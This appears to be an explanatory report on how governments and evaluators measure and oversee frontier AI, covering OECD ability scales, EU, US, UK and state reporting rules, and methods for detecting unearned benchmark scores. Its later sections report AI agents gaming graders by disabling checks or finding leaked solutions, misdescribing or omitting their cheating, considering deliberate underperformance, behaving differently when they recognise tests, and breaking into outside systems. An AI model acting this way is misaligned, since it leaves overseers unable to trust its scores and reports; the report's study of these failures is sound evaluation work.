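The OECD found AI closest to occupations that involve administrative work, routine information processing and other codifiable tasks, and furthest from those that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 2.0 for production occupations, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and educational occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services.

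Any error in the ratings carries over into these figures. The OECD had published no newer ratings when the measure came out, so "current AI" most likely means the systems of November 2024. If AI has improved since then, the gaps are too large, and by different amounts for different jobs. For example, an office job might require level 4 in language and problem solving, and a roofing job level 2 in problem solving and level 4 in manipulation. Adding up the shortfalls under the published ratings gives the office job a gap of 3 and the roofing job a gap of 2. If AI's true level in problem solving is now 4, the office job's gap falls to 1 and the roofing job's stays at 2, so the office job becomes the more exposed of the two.

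Because the OECD uses the best system on each scale, its ratings can overstate what any single system can do. A job that requires level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving would show no gap between its requirements and AI's abilities. Yet by the OECD's ratings, no single system could do the job, because the language models were at level 1 in problem solving and the planning programs can't hold a conversation. An employer would have to combine the two, and the OECD warns that abilities from narrow applications may be hard to integrate.

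Subtracting levels also assumes that they are evenly spaced, but the OECD defines them by differences in kind. Moving from level 2 to level 3 could take decades in manipulation and a year in language, yet either step would reduce the gap by one.

Occupational data add further errors. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises most existing exposure measures for relying on O*NET and treating each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks, even though jobs with the same title can differ considerably. The OECD says real effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices, so even a perfect gap index would not forecast job losses.

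### The value of expert-set levels

The scales are much easier to read than a list of benchmark scores. A school minister can learn from the vision scale that a level 3 system copes with known variations in lighting but may struggle outside its domain, and can ask whether a proposed product needs more than that. The scales also cover abilities, such as social interaction, for which there are few test results to combine into a statistical score.

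A developer would also find it hard to raise a model's level by gaming one test. Training on questions like those in MMLU-Pro might raise the model's score there, but experts who consider six dimensions of language would still see its poor reasoning. However, the experts draw on the available literature, so a developer can influence them by choosing which results to publish.

The drawback is that the ratings change slowly and show little detail. A model can improve greatly within a level without changing its rating. All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD calls this an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The staff's statement that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales" therefore partly reflects this design, as well as the evidence.

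The descriptions of the levels stay useful for longer than the ratings, and a ministry could use them to specify what it needs from a system and then commission its own tests. The ratings would be safer to use if the OECD printed the experts' uncertainty and the date beside each one, such as "2 to 3, November 2024" for language.

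## What developers must report to public bodies

The OECD's experts rated AI mostly from published evidence, but developers also hold test results they never publish. Governments obtain some of these through laws and negotiated agreements. At the end of 2026, the European Union had the most detailed reporting rules, two American states had passed shorter ones, and the US federal government and the United Kingdom relied mainly on voluntary access.

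### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the duties in another way. The rules on testing are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website.

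A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what changes would invalidate that reasoning. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method, the elicitation and any comparison with human scores. It must also attach available reports from outside evaluators. It may redact its own report to the AI Office only where national security law requires this.

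The developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can easily miss errors. In the invented network-repair test, the model opened a solution file on eight of the 200 items. If each sample is the transcript for one item, the chance that five samples include at least one of those eight is 1 − (192/200 × 191/199 × 190/198 × 189/197 × 188/196), or about 19 per cent. The AI Office would need 62 samples for a 95 per cent chance. The developer must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but that requirement helps only if the developer has noticed the problem.

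The AI Office can let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report with its reasons for release. Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Developers must report a model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and in a death within ten days.

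### The three qualities in Appendix 3

Before release, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment. The evaluations in it must meet Appendix 3 of the chapter, which requires them to have three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Ways to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible for the test as run | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test items out of training data, reading transcripts |
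| External validity | The result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | Describing how the test differs from real conditions, varying the test environment |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Peer review, repetition by outsiders, giving the AI Office the data and code securely |

A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. A contaminated version of the network-repair test that gave 76 per cent on every run would be reproducible but not internally valid. A carefully run test on simulated networks would lack external validity if real networks were much harder to repair, for instance because their users keep changing them.

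The Code sets no minimum sample size or maximum margin of error. One developer could use 50 items and another 1,000, and both could say their samples were large enough. For a score of 70 per cent, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points with 50 items and 1.4 with 1,000. The AI Office would have to decide whether 6.5 points is acceptable for the risk in question.

Appendix 3 is stricter about elicitation. Developers must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it would, and must test it with tools that match those ordinary users are likely to have. A score from a plain prompt is therefore not enough if attackers would build a scaffold.

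### Who may check the evaluations

Developers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model and give them enough time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. The developer chooses the evaluator but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

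A developer is exempt from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of this kind, so the second exemption could often apply.

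The AI Office can test a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Office can demand, which may include the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts, and must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

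The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. This helps keep the test items secret even when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

These powers are strong on paper, but repeating a difficult evaluation takes skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

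### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Before August it had to negotiate, and PPC Land (2026) reported that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model.

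Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes supervision before that date as very cooperative.

The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal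 investigations could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The companies may have a legal defence if the AI Act doesn't cover models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Under the Code, signatories should manage risks throughout development, including before release, but the Code is only one way of complying with the Act and can't extend its scope.

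### The American voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

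Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Press reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describe this as 30 days before wider release. Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, instead counts back from release to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model early. If those partners got the model two weeks before the public, the government could start testing it 44 days before public release.

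The order's section creating the framework says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could still lead to stronger oversight.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The order's assurance did not prevent this, because it limits only what that section authorises. A developer that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its models has a strong reason to volunteer its own for testing.

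The public does not know the terms of the White House framework for testing AI models. Officials finalised it around the start of August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

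On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that it withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did this despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. To justify withholding the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

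There are good reasons to keep classified cyber tasks secret, but Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners are and what legal authority the framework rests on. Answering those two questions would not reveal any test items.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

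The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries can cover risks that arise before a release-day report, since a developer may use a model for months before selling it. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

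New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the agreed version, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Neither state's law requires developers to hand over transcripts or test items, so officials can't recalculate a score from what they receive.

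### The United Kingdom and a comparison

AISI had not gained statutory powers by the end of 2026. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but AISI still tests models by agreement. A British law might not have prevented the 17-day loss of early access in September, because American developers would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

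| Channel | Who produces the number | Raw results handed over | Can the body repeat the test? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developer and outside evaluators | At least five samples per evaluation, more on request | Yes, by legal order | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| US federal framework | Government, with classified benchmarks | Government has its own | While the developer cooperates | Not even the framework |
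| California and New York | Developer | No | No | Developers' safety plans and summaries |
| UK AISI | AISI | AISI has its own | While the developer cooperates | What AISI chooses to publish |

The EU has the strongest legal position but starts from the developer's own measurements. AISI makes its own measurements and publishes many of them, but it could lose access to the next model. AISI is the most useful of these bodies for a reader who wants to know how well a named model performs at cyber tasks, even though it has the weakest powers.

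### Data from systems in use

Most of these reports concern tests before release. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments also collect data on what happens after release. Officials would link information on which industries adopt a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows.

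Linking incident reports to usage data matters because a count of incidents means little without the amount of use. Suppose a government receives 40 reports of harm from medical chatbots and 30 from legal ones. If people consulted the medical chatbots 2 million times and the legal ones 300,000 times, the medical chatbots had two reported incidents per 100,000 consultations and the legal ones had ten, a rate five times as high.

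Stein and colleagues listed data that governments could ask for, such as the number of users, use by sector and region, the purpose of users' requests, and how often applications let a model use tools. The company that runs a model on its servers knows the volume of use, while the maker of an application is more likely to know what people use it for. If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be no company that has this data.

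Governments already collect comparable data in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with data on the wider population to decide whether a drug needs a new warning. Britain's statistics office receives aggregated figures from payment companies. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring has a mixed record. For example, accident investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

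NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The examples in the table are invented and concern a system that writes medical notes for a hospital.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
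| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of notes with errors, month by month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes of downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often doctors sign notes without reading them |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract patient data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Records kept longer than the law allows |
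| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on patients' health across many hospitals |

A test before release can miss much of what these categories cover. A system might score 95 per cent on sample notes and still cause harm because doctors stop checking its work. Measuring models in ordinary use also matters because they may behave differently when they detect a test.

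Rao and colleagues deliberately left out the adoption of AI across the economy, which Stein and colleagues wanted governments to track. They also imposed no duties. Their main contribution is a list of unsolved problems, such as how to detect a gradual decline in performance, how to keep logs when a system runs on many companies' equipment, and who should do the monitoring. If a government ordered companies to report on all six categories today, it could not easily compare the figures, because the field lacks validated methods and even common terms.

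### Burden, trade secrets and selective reporting

Reporting costs money, and several governments may ask for the same information in different forms. If a thief stole a model and used it to injure people, the developer would have five days to report the incident in the EU, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, assuming all three sets of rules applied.

The EU's Code limits the burden on developers by letting small companies give less detail and by allowing developers to reuse earlier assessments that still apply. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 companies would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If the Commission doesn't, the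 objection that these duties are too burdensome will become much stronger, and the AI Office will have hundreds of reports to read.

Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. A description of a model's training could help a rival copy it, and figures on how much each industry uses the model could show a rival which markets are still open. EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information, and developers can remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries they publish. California also lets companies redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.

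Stein and colleagues point out that where governments have promised companies full secrecy, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. Publishing totals for a whole industry would protect individual companies better than publishing each company's figures. But if a market has only two or three large companies, each could work out much of the others' business from the total.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these problems to solve. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the best results have the most reason to take part. Legal duties reduce this bias but don't remove it, because the developer still decides which evaluations are "relevant". In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, since the most demanding duties rely on self-declaration. The AI Office's powers to demand more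 samples and run its own tests are a good solution if it uses them often enough that developers expect to be caught. Its whistleblower channel may also reveal evaluations that a company left out.

Incident counts can mislead even when every company is honest. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 90 of them, while another has 200 and detects 40. The more careful developer reports more than twice as many incidents, although it had half as many. If officials or journalists rank companies by these counts, they will reward the one that looked less carefully. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes some of the incentive not to look. A regulator could also ask each developer how it searches for incidents and plant a few harmless test cases to see how many it finds.

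## Detecting scores that were not earned

A developer can report every result honestly and still publish a score that its model didn't earn. An AI agent can use tools such as a web browser to reach the right answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend. An automatic grader that checks only the final result will count this as a success.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In December 2025 NIST published an account by two CAISI researchers, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, who had searched the centre's old test transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule. Hamin and Edelman did not try to judge whether a model understood that its solution was improper, because the score misleads either way.

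Two kinds of cheating can give an AI agent a score it did not earn. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the solution during the test, for instance on the internet. Unlike contamination of training data, this can affect even a model whose training ended before the benchmark existed. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. For example, one model had to fix a bug that caused a check in a program to fail, and it disabled the check instead.

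| Benchmark | The agent's task | How some agents cheated | Transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string in a hacking puzzle | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
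| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a particular security flaw | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed every case but the search may have missed others. The effect can be much larger on other tests. NIST cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

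The percentages also combine models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI names five models, each of which attempted 498 tasks once. It found two cases of code lookup, both by OpenAI's o3, and five cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. The grader gaming cases made up 0.2 per cent of all 2,490 attempts, but 1 per cent of o4-mini's attempts. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes. That test had only 15 tasks, so one faulty task could change a model's score by up to 6.7 percentage points.

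### How a low rate can change a ranking

Suppose models A and B each attempt 500 tasks. A solves 352 (70.4 per cent) and B solves 349 (69.8 per cent). Reviewers then find that A cheated on five of the tasks it solved, as o4-mini did, and that B never cheated. If they count those five as failures, A drops to 347 (69.4 per cent) and B takes the lead. If three other models took the same test without cheating, the cheating rate across all five models would be five in 2,500 attempts, or 0.2 per cent.

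Leaderboards rank models on gaps this small, even though each score has a standard error of about two percentage points and the result should be read as a tie both before and after the correction. A larger test would still put the model that keeps to the intended rules at a disadvantage. With 50,000 tasks, the standard error would shrink to 0.2 points, but A would still gain a full point from cheating on 1 per cent of them.

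### Reviewing transcripts step by step

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models to screen them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, set out a general procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*.

Evaluators first read some transcripts and write down what counts as a violation, with examples of what doesn't. CAISI found that its own instructions for CVE-Bench had been unclear. It had forbidden models to look up additional details of the flaw, although it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. It also hadn't told them that they had to use that flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new wording, which permits the download and states that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. The clearer rules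 also reduced false alarms in the screening.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each transcript. Each reviewer receives definitions of cheating, the original score and the intended solution, and rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. While developing the system, CAISI preferred reviewers that flagged too many cases, because people can discard a false alarm but are unlikely to look at a case that no reviewer flagged.

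People then check the screening results. They need to read some transcripts that the screening did not flag to estimate how many cases it missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend that these readers know neither the screening result nor what the researchers hope to find.

Suppose a screening model flags 60 of 2,000 transcripts, and readers confirm cheating in 45 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 75 per cent. The readers also check a random 200 of the 1,940 unflagged transcripts and find one more case. This suggests that the screening missed about ten cases (1/200 × 1,940), so its recall, the share of real cases that it caught, is about 82 per cent (45/55). But the estimate of ten depends on a single transcript. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost none to about 53, so the total could be from about 45 to nearly 100. When cheating is rare, evaluators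 have to read many transcripts that contain no cheating to narrow this range.

Checking a scanner against human labels can't show that its definition of the behaviour is complete. Dubois and colleagues built a scanner to detect refusals, and it agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 400 samples. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable. Their definition of refusal didn't mention this, so they expanded it.

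Finally, evaluators repair the test and settle how to treat the affected scores. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. These restrictions also limit legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, which agents had done in the tests and could do for a real user. CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common. Its account gives no corrected scores, so readers can't tell how much its earlier results would have changed.

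### Attempts to cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes attempted to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts, while CAISI's percentages count only successes, so the higher figure doesn't mean that cheating had become many times more common since CAISI's study. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successes. For example, all the models in one comparison sometimes guessed at Cybench's secret strings, but none guessed correctly.

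AISI also tested two simpler ways of detecting cheating, and neither was reliable. When it asked models about their actions afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to examine what a model did as well as what it wrote.

AISI manually reviews transcripts before it publishes capability results, and states that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. This assurance is reasonable for now, but AISI expects its methods may become less effective as models improve.

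It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST describes an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made versions of benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. More capable models generally cheated more on these. On its own tests, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat. The results may differ because the tasks did, since a more capable model has less need to cheat when an honest solution exists.

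### Scores that are too low

Transcripts can also show that a score understates what a model can do. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Several agents tended to give up on difficult tasks.

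Suppose an agent refuses 10 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 90. Its score is 45 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. The lower figure better describes what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is closer to what someone could do with a version that has no safeguards. The higher figure is only an estimate, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

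Faulty tasks can have a much larger effect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test in which an agent must follow an airline's policies while talking to a simulated customer. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, averaged over 13 agents, from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been 1.6 per cent (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

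Kirgis and colleagues found these errors by starting with tasks that almost every agent failed, then checking each one by hand. This is a sensible way to find impossible tasks, but it is less likely to find tasks that agents pass too easily, so the corrected average could be too high.

Large corrections to scores don't always change the ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. A correlation of about that size would result if 12 of the agents each moved two places and the rest stayed where they were. A buyer choosing between neighbouring agents might still care about such a change.

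Bad settings and deliberate underperformance can lower a score too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean a provider is running the model in a degraded form. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, though it sometimes shows in a model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which o3 considered giving wrong answers to physics questions because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

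### Models that recognise tests

A model can complete a test honestly and still behave differently in real use if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Their standard collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess a model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

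They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. The figure rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's.

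Comparisons between developers are less certain because every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Anthropic's models as more like real use, so the results depend partly on which models wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, which a model working on a task may not consider. They treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

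Models' unprompted comments give a lower bound on how often they notice they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but warns that they may notice without writing it down.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether models' values bias their answers, and reports that the measured bias fell in almost all the models shown when a note said the prompt was part of an evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings could be correct, because an explicit note is a stronger signal than a model's own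 suspicion.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real. It classifies 80 per cent of tests correctly, but mistakes 20 per cent of real conversations for tests. Evaluators would measure a violation rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), while the rate in real use would be 8.2 per cent (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10). Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

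A model recognising that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. A model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the test, provided it didn't use that knowledge to cheat or underperform.

### Deciding what to do with a faulty score

An evaluator that finds a fault can exclude the affected results, correct them, or publish them with a warning. In extreme cases, it can refuse to publish a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

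Marking every suspicious success as a failure is simple but can be too harsh. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions among the answers of one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. It blocked the pages that leaked the answers and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. In the same exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 were still correct. Overall, the models could answer 13 of the 22 questions without the leak.

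The choice of method can also decide a ranking. In the earlier example, model A cheated on five of 500 tasks and model B scored 69.8 per cent. If A's five attempts count as failures, it scores 69.4 per cent and ranks below B. If the evaluator discards them, A scores 347 out of 495, or 70.1 per cent, and ranks above B. If A repeats the five tasks without the loophole and solves three, it scores 70.0 per cent and also ranks above B.

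One could also argue for leaving such scores alone, since a model that finds a shortcut has shown some kind of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. Their reply is convincing for software repairs copied from a later version of the code, but weaker for some cyber tests. If an agent crashes a server without using the intended flaw, the result doesn't show that it can exploit that flaw, but it is still useful for a security agency to know that the agent can crash the server.

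Sometimes the choice changes the result so much that no single score is credible. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
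| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. METR still concluded, based on scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but it is much less independent than one based on METR's own test, because it relies partly on the developer's scores. METR also can't tell from a past trend whether a new model departs from it.

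Evaluators could also use these choices to get the result they want. Suppose a government agency compares a domestic model with a foreign one, and each cheats successfully on 10 of 500 tasks. If reviewers check all of the foreign model's successes but only a fifth of the domestic model's, they will find about ten cases of cheating by the foreign model and two by the domestic one, lowering their scores by 2 and 0.4 percentage points respectively. Each correction is justified, but the comparison is biased against the foreign model. Reviewers can introduce this bias without being dishonest, because people tend to look harder for errors in results that surprise them.

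An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing its rules before it sees any results. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that every entrant must supply transcripts of all successful attempts, and that an attempt that exploits a loophole scores zero. This treats entrants equally, but reviewing only successful attempts can't find scores that are too low.

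Outsiders can check an evaluator's corrections to scores if it publishes the original and corrected scores along with the transcripts. The public ranking for SWE-bench includes transcripts, so when users discovered that agents could find later fixes in the code's history, others could assess how much this had affected the results. For tests that must stay secret, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks.

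## Rules for choosing, running and reporting tests

Evaluators can influence a score without meaning to if they decide what counts as cheating, or which prompt is fair, after seeing the results. In 2026 public bodies published advice on making such decisions beforehand. NIST covered the whole process in a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), and the statistics in a report, AI 800-3. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote a guide for third-party evaluators. All three documents are voluntary, but officials can use them to filter out published scores from tests that fail the checks.

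### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

NIST wrote the draft AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, whether they work for a developer, a user of AI or an outside evaluator. It covers benchmarks that software grades, and gives its advice in the order that testers do the work. NIST acknowledges that testers can't answer every question about a system with these benchmarks, but considers them useful to organisations that are short of time, money or expertise.

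| Stage | What evaluators should do | Faults the checks can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it | A test of the wrong ability, or items the model has already seen |
| Running | Design the procedure, write the code, run the test, and find and fix bugs | An unsuitable prompt, a broken grader or missing records |
| Reporting | Analyse the results, share details and data, and limit the claims | A lead that is due to chance, or a conclusion the test can't support |

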